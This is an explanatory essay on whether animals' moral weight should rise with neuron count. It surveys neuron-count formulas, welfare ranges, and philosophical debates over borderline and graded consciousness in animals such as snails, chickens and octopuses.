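# Should the moral weight of animals rise continuously with neuron count?

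## The claim and the terms it uses

Neuron-count weighting is a way of comparing harms and benefits across species by basing how much an animal's welfare counts on the number of neurons, or nerve cells, in its brain. A cow's welfare therefore counts for more than a chicken's, and a chicken's for more than a snail's. People who hold the view often add that the weight declines smoothly with neuron count, with no point at which animals abruptly stop mattering. The question is an ethical one, but much of the argument over it concerns philosophy of mind and neuroscience.

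Ordinary choices already call for some scale of this kind. Scott Alexander (2021), in *Moral Costs Of Chicken Vs. Beef*, considered an American who eats the national average of 250,000 calories of meat a year. A cow yields about 405,000 calories and a chicken about 3,000, so that is roughly half a cow or 80 chickens. Someone who wants to cause less suffering but will not give up meat has to decide which is worse. Counting heads, which sets an exchange rate of one cow to one chicken, favours beef by a wide margin. The two diets tie if a cow matters 135 times as much as a chicken, and above that rate chicken is the better choice. Alexander noted that cows have about six times as many neurons in the cortex as chickens, guessed that most people value a cow at about ten chickens, and rounded up generously to 20. At that rate half a cow counts as ten chickens, against 80, so beef is still the better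 choice.

The view combines two claims. The first is that no sharp threshold separates animals that matter morally from animals that don't. A sharp threshold would be an exact point on some scale below which animals don't matter at all and above which they do. The second claim is that moral weight rises with neuron count. Either claim could be true and the other false, so an argument for one doesn't by itself support the other. Someone might think that moral weight closely follows neuron count among mammals and birds, but that animals below some exact level of mental ability don't matter at all. Someone else might think that there is no sharp threshold, but that moral weight depends on something other than neuron count, such as how flexibly an animal can learn.

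Neurons come in whole numbers, so "continuously" can only mean that a small difference in neuron count never makes a large difference in moral weight. This still allows an exact starting point. For example, a rule could give no weight to animals with up to 10,000 neurons and let weight rise gradually from zero above that, which would create a sharp threshold but no jump. The smooth view in its full form has neither. A jump would be odder than a threshold, because one animal would count for a great deal while a nearly identical one counted for nothing.

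### The formula

The usual way to write the second claim is

weight = (n / n_human)^a

Here n is the number of neurons in the animal's brain, n_human is the number in a human brain, and the scaling exponent a sets how steeply weight rises with neuron count. A human has a weight of 1 by definition. Human brains have about 86 billion neurons, about 390 times as many as the 220 million or so in chicken brains. If a = 1, weight is proportional to neuron count, and a given share of a chicken's welfare counts for about 1/390 as much as the same share of a human's. Doubling an animal's neurons multiplies its weight by 2^a, which is less than double if a is below 1 and more than double if a is above 1. The chicken's weight is about 1/20 at a = 0.5 and about 1/150,000 at a = 2. At a = 0, every animal with a brain has the same weight as a human.

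Mark Budolfson and Dean Spears (2020) gave the formula in this form in *Quantifying Animal Well-Being and Overcoming the Challenge of Interspecies Comparisons*, with exponents of 1 and 2 as their worked cases. They modelled it on how economists estimate human well-being. Because nobody can measure well-being directly, economists estimate it from consumption, using a curve whose bend depends on a parameter the analyst chooses. Budolfson and Spears replaced consumption with neuron count and the bend parameter with the exponent. The result represents an animal's capacity for well-being. To calculate actual well-being, they multiply that capacity by how well the animal is doing relative to what its species can achieve, by the length of its life, and by the number of such animals. They called neuron count an "overly simplistic illustration" of a proxy. They thought it might serve in a global analysis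 that sorts animals into a few crude groups, such as mammals and insects, but recommended richer measures wherever accuracy about particular species matters.

The neuron counts are uncertain. *Vertebrate neuron counts* (Fabiano, 2023) gives the chicken figure as 220.84 million. The human figure comes from the brains of four men aged 50 to 71, and Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argued that the published data support only a range from 61 to 99 billion. That range would put the ratio of human to chicken neurons between about 280 and 450. This uncertainty matters less than the choice of exponent, because raising a from 1 to 2 divides the chicken's weight by another 390. The result also depends on which neurons are counted. Alexander's comparison used the cortex, while the formula above uses the whole brain, and in some animals most of the nervous system is outside the brain.

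Several writers connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and effort to where they do the most good, have used or explored the idea. On the website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik set out the arguments for and against weighting animals by brain size and remained undecided. Before the essay on beef, Alexander asked readers to rate the value of different animals for *Cortical Neuron Number Matches Intuitive Perceptions Of Moral Value Across Animals* (2019), and later partly retracted the result. The philosopher William MacAskill used neuron count as a rough measure in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), and Fabiano's estimates were background work for the book. Adam Shriver, writing for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, has since argued that neuron count should be only one measure among several.

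### Welfare, weight and status

Whether the formula is plausible depends on what its output is supposed to measure, and several distinct things are on offer.

In this debate, "consciousness" means phenomenal consciousness. A creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature, and a state is conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Is There Something It's Like to Be a Garden Snail?*, defines the term by example. The sting of a stubbed toe and a song running annoyingly through one's head are conscious, while the brain's regulation of the heartbeat is not. Sentience is the narrower capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, so a creature that saw colours but never enjoyed or minded anything would be conscious without being sentient. Philosophers call the good or bad feel of an experience its valence. The pain of a burn is a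 valenced experience, while the sight of a grey wall usually is not.

A creature has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. A hen has moral status if hurting her is bad for her own sake, whereas a car has none because scratching it is bad only for its owner's sake. A creature with moral status can still have very little moral weight, which is how much its welfare counts in a comparison, usually relative to a human's. For example, the formula gives a chicken a weight of 1/390.

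An animal's welfare range is the difference between the best and the worst welfare it can have at a given time. Rethink Priorities illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose human welfare runs from −50 to 50 and chicken welfare from −5 to 5, so that the chicken's range is a tenth of the human's. Suppose also that a hen in a conventional cage spends the year at −2.5, halfway from zero to her worst possible welfare, and a cage-free hen spends it at −1.25, a quarter of the way. Moving a hen out of the cage then gains 1.25 units for the year. A year of full human health is worth 50 units, so the reform does as much good per hen as adding 2.5% of a healthy human year. This comparison requires some figure for the chicken's welfare range relative to the human's.

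What counts toward an animal's welfare range depends on what makes a life go well. Hedonism is the view that only valenced experiences, those that feel good or bad, matter to how well a life goes. On that view, a hen who cannot dust-bathe is worse off only if she feels worse for it. Someone who rejects hedonism might say that she has lost something even if she feels no worse.

A further question is whether equal amounts of welfare count equally. Unitarianism is the view that they do. If a hen and a man are in equally bad pain for an hour, the two pains are equally important to stop. Hierarchicalism is the view that the same amount of welfare counts for more in some creatures than in others, so the man's pain could be more important to stop even though it feels no worse. A unitarian can still give hens a low weight, but only by holding that hens cannot feel pain as bad as a man's, or cannot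 enjoy anything as much.

The formula can therefore be read in two ways. Neuron count might estimate an animal's welfare range, which is a claim about minds that unitarians can accept, or it might estimate how much a fixed amount of welfare matters, which is a hierarchical moral claim. Both readings have been offered in connection with the same book. Reason's *Counting Neurons and the Moral Standing of People vs. Animals* reports that MacAskill offered neuron count as a rough way to allow for differences in capacity for well-being. Fabiano, in the background work, offered it as an imperfect proxy for moral status, understood as a matter of degree. A discovery that chickens feel pain as sharply as people do would refute the claim about welfare ranges but not the hierarchical claim. Anyone who accepted both claims, with a = 1 for each, would have to multiply by 1/390 twice, which gives a =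 2.

### Four ideas about one snail

Talk of consciousness "fading out" down the scale of animals can mean at least four things, which are easier to distinguish using the garden snail as an example. Garden snails have about 60,000 neurons in their central nervous system. They seek higher ground when surrounded by water, and they balance eating and mating according to how hungry they are. Snails and their relatives can learn to avoid a food after a single bad experience with it. Schwitzgebel asks whether there is anything it is like to be a garden snail, and finds "yes", "no" and "neither" all plausible.

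A snail would be a borderline case of consciousness if it were neither determinately true nor determinately false that it has experiences. Baldness has borderline cases, since no single hair marks the difference between a bald man and one who is not. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, argues that consciousness has them too, and warns against confusing them with experiences whose content is vague. Someone who pictures a speckled hen without picturing any particular number of speckles is definitely having an experience. In the same way, a snail that saw only a blur of light and dark would definitely be conscious. The claim that no sharp threshold divides the animals that matter from the rest relies on borderline cases, but they imply very little beyond that. A person's membership of a club can be borderline while the paperwork is half done, yet no full member is more of a member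 than another. Similarly, the snail might be a borderline case while every clearly conscious animal is conscious to the same extent and capable of equally bad pain. Nor does a borderline case require ignorance, because someone who knew everything about snails might know that the snail is one.

The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield, whose lecture Tomasik summarises on Reducing Suffering, likens consciousness to a dimmer switch, because it comes in degrees. A snail could then be definitely conscious, but only to a very low degree. That would not tell us how bad the snail's pains are. Greenfield ties the degree of consciousness to the size of the groups of neurons that become active together, and observes that these groups shrink during some pleasures in which people lose their sense of self. Such pleasures are among the most intense emotional states people have.

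Two equally conscious animals can differ in their amount of welfare. If a snail were definitely conscious, and as fully conscious as any other animal, but the worst possible injury felt to it like a mild itch, its welfare range would be small. Similarly, a woman with a slight headache feels much less pain than a woman in labour but is no less conscious. If neuron-count weighting is a claim about welfare ranges, it requires differences of this kind, and showing that consciousness has borderline cases or comes in degrees does not by itself establish them.

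The last idea is our own uncertainty about snails. Perhaps they either suffer exactly as badly as people or feel nothing, and there is a fact of the matter that nobody is in a position to know. Schwitzgebel gives two reasons to expect this ignorance to continue. A theory good enough to settle which animals are conscious would have to start from an assumption about how widespread consciousness is, which is what's in dispute. Theories of consciousness also rely on introspection and verbal report, which come only from humans.

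In a calculation of expected harm, doubt about whether an animal feels anything can have the same effect as a small welfare range. Someone who gives snails a one in ten chance of suffering as badly as people will expect the same harm from crushing one as someone who is certain that snails suffer a tenth as badly. Proof that snails are sentient would raise the first person's estimate tenfold but wouldn't change the second's. Rethink Priorities therefore estimates an animal's welfare range on the assumption that it is sentient, then adjusts for the probability that it is. If someone gives snails a low weight because they suspect that such a tiny brain can't feel anything, and then discounts that weight because snails may not be sentient, they have counted the same doubt twice.

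## Whether a sharp line divides conscious from nonconscious animals

We may never find out whether snails are conscious, but consciousness could still have an exact boundary that we can't detect. In *Borderline consciousness*, Schwitzgebel argues by elimination that it has no exact boundary. Either nothing is conscious, everything is conscious, a sharp line separates conscious things from nonconscious ones, or some things are borderline cases. These are the only options, so anyone who rejects the first three must accept borderline cases.

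He calls the sharp-line option saltation, meaning a leap. If it is true, one species of toad might have barely enough of whatever consciousness requires, while an almost identical species does not. If humans are the only conscious animals alive today, the leap could have happened in the past, between *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus*.

### Everything or nothing

Panpsychism is the view that everything is conscious, but a panpsychist who thinks that single electrons are conscious still has to say which collections of particles are. If every collection is conscious, even a pair of electrons with one in a snail and one on the Moon, then each particle in a human body belongs to something like 10^(10^79) conscious systems, one for every combination with the other particles in the observable universe. Most panpsychists would rather say that the snail is a conscious system and the scattered pair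 is not. They then need a boundary between the combinations that are conscious and those that aren't, and that boundary will be either sharp or blurred.

Eliminativists deny that consciousness exists because they think philosophers have built so many false assumptions into the concept that nothing fits it, such as that consciousness is immaterial or that people can't be wrong about their own. Schwitzgebel offers them a substitute, "quasi-consciousness", which is whatever scientifically respectable property the standard examples of experience share and the standard examples of unconscious processing lack. Eliminativists presumably agree that people have this property and stones don't, so they face the same choice between a sharp line and borderline cases. Brown and Papineau, in *Illusionism and A Posteriori Physicalism; No Fact of the Matter*, observe that philosophers who call consciousness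 an illusion and physicalists who call it real agree that everything concrete consists of fundamental physical entities. They trace the remaining dispute to indeterminacy in the word "conscious". If they are right, eliminativism is hardly a separate answer to the question about snails.

### What consciousness depends on

Consciousness could have borderline cases, as baldness does, or a sharp boundary, as an electron's lowest energy state does. Baldness has borderline cases because it depends on how much hair a man has, which is a matter of degree. An electron is either in its lowest energy state or not, if we leave aside quantum superpositions.

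On most theories that explain consciousness by ordinary biological or functional processes, consciousness resembles baldness in having no sharp boundary. An animal is conscious if it has enough of some feature, but nothing in the theory determines exactly how much is enough. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely enough for memory, speech, planning and other systems to use it, but the theory doesn't specify how many systems it must reach or for how long. Other theories tie consciousness to certain kinds of learning, such as associating two events separated by a gap in time, but animals differ in how long a gap they can bridge, with which senses and under what conditions. Theories based on self-representation, which require an animal to represent its own mental states, face the same difficulty, since such representations range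 from crude to elaborate. Even having a brain is a matter of degree, since some animals' nerve cells cluster only loosely.

Integrated information theory is an exception. Schwitzgebel's *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness* acknowledges that the theory's axioms require a sharp line. But the theory also allows very simple systems to be conscious, which brings it close to panpsychism. It therefore gives little support to a sharp line between conscious and nonconscious animals.

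### Sudden transitions

Perhaps nervous systems grow more complex from species to species without producing any experience until one more connection produces it. Gradual causes sometimes have abrupt effects. Water cools steadily and then freezes, and the voltage across a neuron's membrane rises gradually, but the neuron either fires or doesn't.

Even these transitions have intermediate stages on close inspection, because ice takes time to form and a beam takes time to break. If borderline consciousness is impossible in principle, the boundary must be sharper than anything in ordinary biology. When water freezes, many of its properties change together, so that people can cut a block out of it or rest a coin on it. Schwitzgebel's main objection is that if consciousness began like that, many abilities and measures of brain activity should also change together wherever it begins.

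No sharp line seems to divide conscious from nonconscious animals. Animals' capacities form something close to a continuum, rather than dividing them into one group with all the usual signs of consciousness and another with none. Changes within a single brain don't reveal a clear line either. Waking changes the brain fairly abruptly, but people already have experiences while dreaming. Under general anaesthesia, different brain networks change at different times, and some patients apparently remain conscious. No one has found a moment in the development of a fetus or infant when everything changes at once.

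A defender of the sharp line could answer that experience can switch on while memory, attention and planning stay almost exactly the same. This protects the line from the evidence but has serious drawbacks. It separates consciousness from the processes that were supposed to explain it, and from the behaviour and brain activity that researchers use to detect it. It also makes consciousness almost epiphenomenal, meaning that it hardly affects what an animal does.

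The best human evidence for sudden transitions comes from global workspace research. In neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene's version of the theory, the sound of a distant car horn either stays within the auditory system or "ignites" and becomes available across the brain, with little in between. In *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel accepts that partial ignition may be rare in human brains, but he attributes this to their single, tightly connected workspace. Snails and octopuses spread their processing over several more loosely connected centres, so information could reach some of them and not others. Such an animal might be a borderline case of having a workspace.

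The most precise recent defence of abrupt change is mathematical. Sebastián and Martínez (2024), in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*, point out that a slow change in one quantity can destroy the stable state in which a system has been resting. In their example, the vividness of a person's experience, H, changes over time according to

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

where L tracks the number of active neurons, on a scale that runs below zero. At L = 0 the brain can rest at a vividness of 1. As L falls, the resting vividness falls gradually as well, reaching about 0.71 at L = −1/4. Below that value the only resting state left is H = 0, so losing one more neuron extinguishes an experience that was still fairly vivid.

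Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, replies that Sebastián and Martínez give no reason to think that vividness obeys such an equation. He adds that H still passes through every value as it falls to zero, at a speed that the equation alone doesn't determine. The second point matters less when comparing species. However slow the collapse, two nearly identical animals on either side of the critical value would settle at very different levels, which the smooth view rules out. The example shows that such a jump is possible. Showing that one occurred would require some sign of it in the animals themselves, and the near-continuum of animal capacities counts against a jump.

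### A tiny beginning

A sharp line need not mark a large change. Having one penny is definitely different from having no money, although the owner is hardly better off. Schwitzgebel calls the corresponding idea about consciousness the luminous penny. A sea anemone might have only very faint experience, such as a barely felt urge to withdraw, while a person has the equivalent of millions. Vision could likewise shrink to a single grey dot before disappearing.

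This version of the sharp line is a much smaller problem for neuron-count weighting, because it involves a threshold but no jump. People who weight animals by neuron count would have to accept that a sharp threshold exists, but they could keep almost all of the weights they assign.

Schwitzgebel asks which animal has the penny, a single speck of experience. A lizard sees in considerable detail, so if it has visual experience at all, that experience is presumably more than a grey dot. Ants and snails also have more than minimal senses. To find senses that are simple enough, one has to look at simpler and simpler animals, and the philosopher David Chalmers followed a similar line of thought as far as the thermostat, which registers only "too cold" or "okay". Defenders of the penny must either come close to panpsychism or accept that some animal has rich senses but only a speck of experience.

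The second possibility is less strange than it sounds. Carruthers (2020) notes in *The Negative Semantic Argument* that the visual processing that guides movement in humans is a standard example of unconscious perception. A lizard might therefore use a great deal of visual information and experience almost none of it. But the graded basis of consciousness still counts against a sharp line at which a tiny amount of experience first appears. Some exact amount of broadcasting, learning or self-representation would have to produce that experience, and these theories give no reason to prefer one amount to another.

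### Imagining a borderline case

Many philosophers find the idea of a borderline experience unintelligible. They say a snail's experience might be extremely dim, but a dim experience is still an experience. Anyone who tries to picture the snail's in-between condition ends up picturing either a faint experience or no experience at all. Human examples have the same problem. Being groggy and confused on waking, for instance, is an experience of confusion, so it is definitely conscious.

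Schwitzgebel feels the pull of this but thinks the demand is incoherent. To imagine a state from the inside is to imagine what it is like, and there is nothing that a borderline state is determinately like. Someone who looked at a crowd through a filter that showed only definitely bald people would see no borderline cases, but would be wrong to conclude that the crowd contained none. David Papineau, in a review of Michael Tye's *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, adds an explanation based on Thomas Nagel's idea that people imagine an experience sympathetically by putting themselves into a state that resembles it. If the target is only borderline conscious, a state that resembles it will be too, so the attempt to imagine it will be at best a borderline success.

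These replies explain why borderline experiences would be hard to imagine even if they existed, but they don't provide a vivid idea of one. Schwitzgebel admits that for now he can only point to clear cases on each side and say that something lies between them. A correct theory of consciousness would help. Suppose scientists knew that a workspace of size X was enough for consciousness and one of size X − 1,000 was not, with no sudden change between them. They could then study creatures with workspaces of X − 360 or X − 742, and borderline consciousness might come to seem as ordinary as a receding hairline.

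### Arguments for sharpness

Michael Antony and Jonathan Simon have based arguments on the difficulty of imagining borderline cases of consciousness. In *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?* (2008), Antony argues that to conceive of borderline cases of anything, people must, roughly, be able to picture a series that runs from clear non-examples to clear examples as some feature gradually changes. For baldness, the series could be men with less and less hair. He finds no such feature for consciousness. Having a point of view doesn't qualify, because anything with a point of view is already conscious. Having a certain brain structure doesn't qualify either, because the concept of consciousness is neutral about whether consciousness is physical.

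Antony (2006), in *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness*, argued that if our concept of consciousness is sharp, and rightly so, then common versions of the leading theories are false, including those that identify experiences with brain states or with functional roles. Schwitzgebel answers that people can refer to something real with a concept they only partly grasp. People in 1500 might have thought that lead shades into gold and that life is all-or-nothing, but the truth is closer to the reverse. Antony allows that the concept of consciousness may one day become graded, as the concept of life did. His argument is therefore mainly about how people now think of consciousness, which is weak evidence about consciousness in animals such as snails.

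In *Vagueness and zombies*, Simon (2016) argues that Antony's conditions are too weak as stated, and that they need more defence on the stronger reading Antony seems to intend. He proposes instead that every borderline case must have some description that shows a competent speaker why it is borderline, rather than just stating that it is. "Five feet ten" does this for "tall" in a room of ordinary European men, and a particular reddish shade does it for "orange". He then argues that no description could do this for consciousness.

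Physical descriptions can't show that an animal is a borderline case of consciousness, because zombies are conceivable. A zombie is a being physically identical to a conscious creature but without any experience. If people can coherently suppose that a slug is a zombie whatever its neurons are doing, then any account of its neurons is compatible with its definitely feeling nothing. Descriptions of experience can't show a borderline case either, because someone drifting off to sleep, or straining to hear a tone so quiet that they can't tell whether they hear it, might cross an exact line without noticing. One could say that a creature is either in pain or feels nothing, and that it is vague which, but showing this would require a borderline case of pain.

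Simon's conclusion holds only if he is right about vagueness and zombies are conceivable. He also concedes that future concepts of the inner nature of matter might supply the missing descriptions. Schwitzgebel doesn't dispute that zombies are conceivable, but he rejects the inference from what people can describe to what exists. His reply is persuasive for animals. If a slug's experience depends on graded processes in its nervous system, people's inability to work out the experience from a description of those processes doesn't give the processes a sharp boundary. Mogensen likewise judges that explicit arguments for a sharp line are few and face significant challenges.

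Goff (2014), in *Orthodox property dualism+the linguistic theory of vagueness=panpsychism*, starts from property dualism, the view that experience is a nonphysical feature of physical things. Dualists of this kind often hold that we grasp the nature of experience simply by having it. Goff adds the theory that vagueness lies in language, and that a word is vague when its users have not settled which of several exact meanings it has. If we fully grasped the nature of consciousness, we should be able to work out all the exact meanings "conscious" might have just by thinking, as we can for "bald" by considering different numbers of hairs. But there seem to be no such alternatives. Goff concludes that it can never be vague whether something is conscious, and from there he argues that everything is conscious. Perkins, in a dissertation on vagueness and the mind, similarly finds that strong forms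 of dualism rule out borderline consciousness. Neither argument has much force for someone who thinks consciousness is a biological or functional process whose nature introspection doesn't reveal.

Michael Tye used to accept borderline cases of consciousness and gave the example of a tone fading into silence. In *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* (2021) he rejected the example, because a listener can hear silence and so has an experience throughout. He then presented a paradox. The physical properties that might underlie consciousness have borderline cases, so consciousness should too, yet nobody can conceive of a borderline case of consciousness. To solve this, he distinguished consciousness from an ingredient of it, which he called consciousness*. He held that this ingredient has no borderline cases and belongs to every fundamental particle, including quarks. On his view, an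 animal is conscious when consciousness* transfers from its particles to states that represent the world and are ready to guide action. He compared this to the way elegant acts sometimes make an elegant play.

Papineau objects that any exact point at which consciousness* transfers would be as arbitrary as the lines Tye set out to avoid, since Tye admits that it can be vague whether a state is ready to guide action in the required way. In *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021), Schwitzgebel adds that Tye never describes a conceivable borderline case of consciousness, even though the lack of one created the paradox. Tye replied in the comments that only what a creature experiences can be borderline, while the element that makes its state an experience is either present or absent.

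Goff and Tye give little support for a line between, say, snails and bees, because both treat consciousness, or an ingredient of it, as universal. Simon's thesis would also be true if every animal were definitely conscious. To derive a sharp line among animals from it, one must also assume that some animals are definitely not conscious.

### From sponge to mammal

A sponge has no neurons, and most people are confident that a dog is conscious. Between them one could place, in order, a box jellyfish, a sea hare (a marine relative of the snail), a garden snail, a honeybee, a lizard and a crow. Where the borderline cases fall in this row depends on what consciousness requires.

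If consciousness requires flexible learning, bees qualify and sea hares apparently do not, which leaves land snails and slugs as plausible borderline cases. This fits Tye's view that honeybees are conscious and box jellyfish are not. If consciousness requires a global workspace, the borderline region is harder to place. Jellyfish and snails both use nerve signals to coordinate movements of the whole body, but it is unclear whether this is enough to count as a global workspace. *Borderline consciousness, phenomenal consciousness, and artificial consciousness* (Chin, 2015) suggests octopuses, fishes and frogs as candidates for borderline consciousness.

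Theories that require sophisticated self-representation for consciousness place the borderline region much higher. Snails and lizards would then presumably have no experience, and the borderline cases might be social mammals and birds, which understand other minds somewhat, but less than humans do. This would matter a great deal for neuron-count weighting, because the doubtful cases would include animals that people farm in large numbers.

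The octopus is hard to place in any such row. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects*, argue that the number of conscious subjects needn't always be a determinate whole number. An animal like the octopus, with several loosely connected processing centres, might then be a borderline case between one subject and several. Whether it is conscious at all is a separate question.

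Another kind of indeterminacy doesn't depend on position in a row. Papineau has compared "conscious" to an old word for whale oil after traders introduce a petroleum product that looks and works the same. Earlier usage doesn't settle whether the word covers the new product. Suppose that "conscious" is similarly unsettled between global broadcasting and self-representation, and that a dog has plenty of the first and little of the second. The dog would then be neither determinately conscious nor determinately nonconscious, and more broadcasting wouldn't change that. Schwitzgebel doubts that the word is so unsettled, because the clear examples of experience seem to share one obvious property. Carruthers raises a related difficulty for anyone who infers partial consciousness from partial abilities. Human experience is closely connected with reporting, reflecting and thinking about one's own thoughts,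 and other animals have some of these abilities in a simple form. But he holds that it makes no sense to call an animal's mental states phenomenally conscious to some degree.

Living species are a poor test of whether the line is sharp. The lineages of sea hares and honeybees separated more than 500 million years ago, so even a clear difference between them could have built up gradually. Evolution's small steps are between parents and offspring. If an exact line exists, some ancestor of the dog that definitely had no experiences produced young that definitely did, although the two generations were almost identical. Mogensen finds such a boundary incredible because humans evolved from single cells through the slow accumulation of mutations.

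Some philosophers, called epistemicists, would accept the boundary anyway, because they hold that every vague word has an exact boundary that nobody can know. On their theory, there was a first conscious ancestor, just as there is a hair whose loss makes a man bald. Schwitzgebel suggests that epistemicists treat his question as asking whether "conscious" is more like "green" or more like an electron's being in its lowest energy state. If it is like "green", the smooth view is wrong that there is no exact point, but that point is no more significant than the edge of green.

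### The distance from the border

A snail on the borderline of consciousness need not have extremely faint experiences. Mogensen explains why using a thought experiment of Chalmers's, in which a surgeon replaces a man's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that do the same job, while the man watches a loud and colourful basketball game. Suppose that consciousness requires a particular overall pattern of activity in living brain tissue, so that by the end he has no experience. Mogensen argues that, partway through, it could be indeterminate whether the man has his original vivid experience and determinate that he has no other. At no stage, then, does he definitely see dull colours. Mogensen compares an experience to a pencilled sentence about bright yellow socks, which describes the socks as equally bright however faintly the writer copies it out.

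Snails' nervous systems differ from people's in organisation as well as materials, so the comparison can't show what a snail's condition is like. But it allows that a snail could be borderline between intense pain and nothing, with no definite mild pain in between. If so, we couldn't judge how much the snail could suffer from how close it is to the border.

The same problem arises for animals that are clearly conscious. One bald man can be closer to the border of baldness than another because he has a few more hairs. Someone might object that consciousness can't be vague unless clear cases of it differ in this way too, and that they don't seem to. Schwitzgebel replies that clear cases might differ after all, for instance in how vivid they are or how widely the brain broadcasts them, though he prefers not to rest his argument on that. He also replies that some vague properties have clear cases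 that are all equally far from the border. Humans, worms, bacteria and trees all seem equally alive, even though biologists can argue about whether viruses are alive.

If consciousness is like life in this respect, borderline cases among simple animals don't help justify weighting bees, chickens and cows differently by neuron count. Consciousness could also vary in degree without having borderline cases. Simon denies that borderline cases exist but allows that consciousness may vary in intensity, as a lamp that is definitely on can be bright or dim.

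## Whether some animals are more conscious than others

Even if experience begins at an exact point, a cow could still be more conscious than a chicken. The philosopher Andrew Y. Lee, in *The Light & the Room*, makes the same point with mass. Some things have more mass than others, but whether something has mass at all is never a matter of degree.

A simple argument for giving more moral weight to animals with more neurons is that they are more conscious and can therefore suffer more. This argument works only if consciousness comes in degrees, which several philosophers deny. The degree of consciousness would also have to rise with neuron count and affect how bad a pain is.

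### The case against degrees

Carruthers holds in *The Negative Semantic Argument* that phenomenal consciousness is all-or-nothing. He accepts that wakefulness and clarity of perception come in degrees, but says that being half awake or seeing a blurred shape in the mist definitely feels like something.

These examples don't show that all conscious creatures are equally conscious. To rule out degrees, Carruthers needs the premise that phenomenal consciousness can't be partial. He accepts global workspace theory and thinks that in human adults the broadcast either happens or doesn't. In other animals, the systems that receive it resemble the human ones in some respects and not in others. Since his premise doesn't allow him to say that a monkey is partly conscious, he concludes that there is no fact of the matter about whether it is conscious. He says the same of human infants and some adults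 with brain damage. We could only stipulate how much resemblance is enough.

Carruthers adds that this doesn't matter, because someone who knew everything about how a monkey's mind works would have nothing more to learn about it. But someone who accepts his theory and doubts his premise could conclude the opposite. If consciousness just is a kind of broadcasting, and some animals have more of it than others, then perhaps some animals are more conscious than others.

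Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen (2016) made a different argument against degrees of consciousness in *Are There Levels of Consciousness?* They criticised the scale that doctors use for patients with brain injuries, which runs from coma to ordinary wakefulness. They argued that to be conscious is to have a subjective point of view, which a creature either has or lacks. Conscious creatures, in their view, differ in what they are conscious of and what they can do with that information. Hohwy said in Monash University's *Changing our understanding of consciousness* that a person is always either conscious or not, and "then it's a matter of how much you're conscious of". A sighted woman is conscious of more than a blind woman, but it would be odd to call the sighted woman more conscious.

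They also argued that global states of consciousness, such as dreaming, sedation and alert wakefulness, don't fall on a single scale. A dreamer may have vivid, elaborate experiences but be unable to answer a question, while a lightly sedated patient may answer simple questions but experience very little. Neither seems more conscious overall, because the dreamer has richer experiences and the patient has more control over behaviour.

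### Lee's reply

Lee defends the idea that consciousness can come in degrees, and distinguishes two things the word "consciousness" might mean. Subjectivity is whatever makes a creature feel some way at all, and phenomenal character is the particular way it feels. Two people could have exactly the same subjectivity while one smells coffee and the other hears a drill.

Lee takes talk of degrees of consciousness to be about subjectivity, meaning whatever makes a creature feel some way at all. One creature might have more subjectivity than another, as one lamp can be brighter than another, whereas it makes little sense to say that the way one creature feels is greater than the way another feels. The blind and sighted women differ in what they experience, but the comparison leaves open whether one could have more subjectivity than the other.

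Consciousness could have several dimensions and still come in degrees. Health and athleticism each have many dimensions, but some people are still healthier or more athletic than others. Bayne, Hohwy and Owen may be right that dreaming and sedation can't be ranked against each other, but both might still rank below alert wakefulness.

Lee also argues that variation in the intensity, vividness and complexity of experiences doesn't make consciousness itself a matter of degree. Trees vary in height, age and number of leaves, but this doesn't make some of them more of a tree than others. In IAI's *Does Consciousness Come in Degrees?*, the philosopher William Lycan observes that some animals perceive more information per second than others, make finer distinctions or have more senses, and he credits these animals with a higher degree of perceptual consciousness. On Lee's account, these could all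 be differences in what the animals experience rather than in how conscious they are.

Lee proposes that one creature is more conscious than another only if it has more of whatever consciousness is. Any measure of how conscious a creature is must therefore be zero if the creature has no experience. Lee illustrates this with a dark room, which stands for such a creature. The room still has a size, so if size measured the degree of consciousness, the creature would be conscious to some degree.

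Whether anything meets the condition depends on which theory of consciousness is correct. On global workspace theory, Lee (2023), in *Degrees of Consciousness*, identifies subjectivity with the workspace itself and not with the information in it. A creature would then be more conscious if it had more of a workspace, for example one that reached more systems, but not simply because it was looking at a busier scene. On higher-order theories, which are based on self-representation, subjectivity is a creature's special awareness of its own mental states. If that awareness comes in degrees, so does consciousness. Lee concludes that most theories imply degrees of consciousness, although nobody can be sure there are any until we know which theory is true.

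Some critics object that the question is ungrammatical, because "conscious" in the phenomenal sense doesn't take words like "more" and "slightly". For example, "There is more something it's like to be a dog than a snail" is not good English. Lee and Mankowitz (2026), in *The Gradability of ‘Conscious’*, reply that "conscious" sometimes behaves as a minimal-standard gradable adjective, like "wet". A towel with any water on it is wet, but one towel can be wetter than another. "Tall" is different, because having some height isn't enough to make a man tall.

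If "conscious" is like "wet", a word that allows degrees, it makes sense to ask whether some animals are more conscious than others, but the grammar isn't evidence that any are. A ranking also wouldn't be enough for the neuron-count formula, which requires ratios. We can tell that one towel is wetter than another without knowing whether it is twice as wet. To find that out, we would have to weigh the water. We would need a similar unit for consciousness before we could say that a chicken is 1/390 as conscious as a person.

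### Profiles instead of ranks

Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020), in *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, extend the case against a single scale from patients to species. They think that the question of whether a human is more conscious than an octopus "barely makes sense". They propose describing each species by a profile with five dimensions:

- Perceptual richness is how much detail an animal consciously perceives. It has to be assessed one sense at a time. Elephants probably have much richer experiences of smell than humans do, but less detailed visual ones.
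- Evaluative richness is how many things an animal's good and bad feelings take into account at once, and how sensitive they are to small changes.
- Unity is how far an animal's experiences at one moment belong to a single point of view.
- Temporality is how far experience forms a continuous stream, and whether the animal can recall its past and imagine its future.
- Selfhood is awareness of oneself as distinct from the world.

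Such profiles are hard to reduce to one number. Crows, for example, probably have richer visual experience than octopuses, at least of colour, since octopuses seem to be colour-blind. But octopuses probably have much richer experience of touch and taste, because their suckers can both feel and taste.

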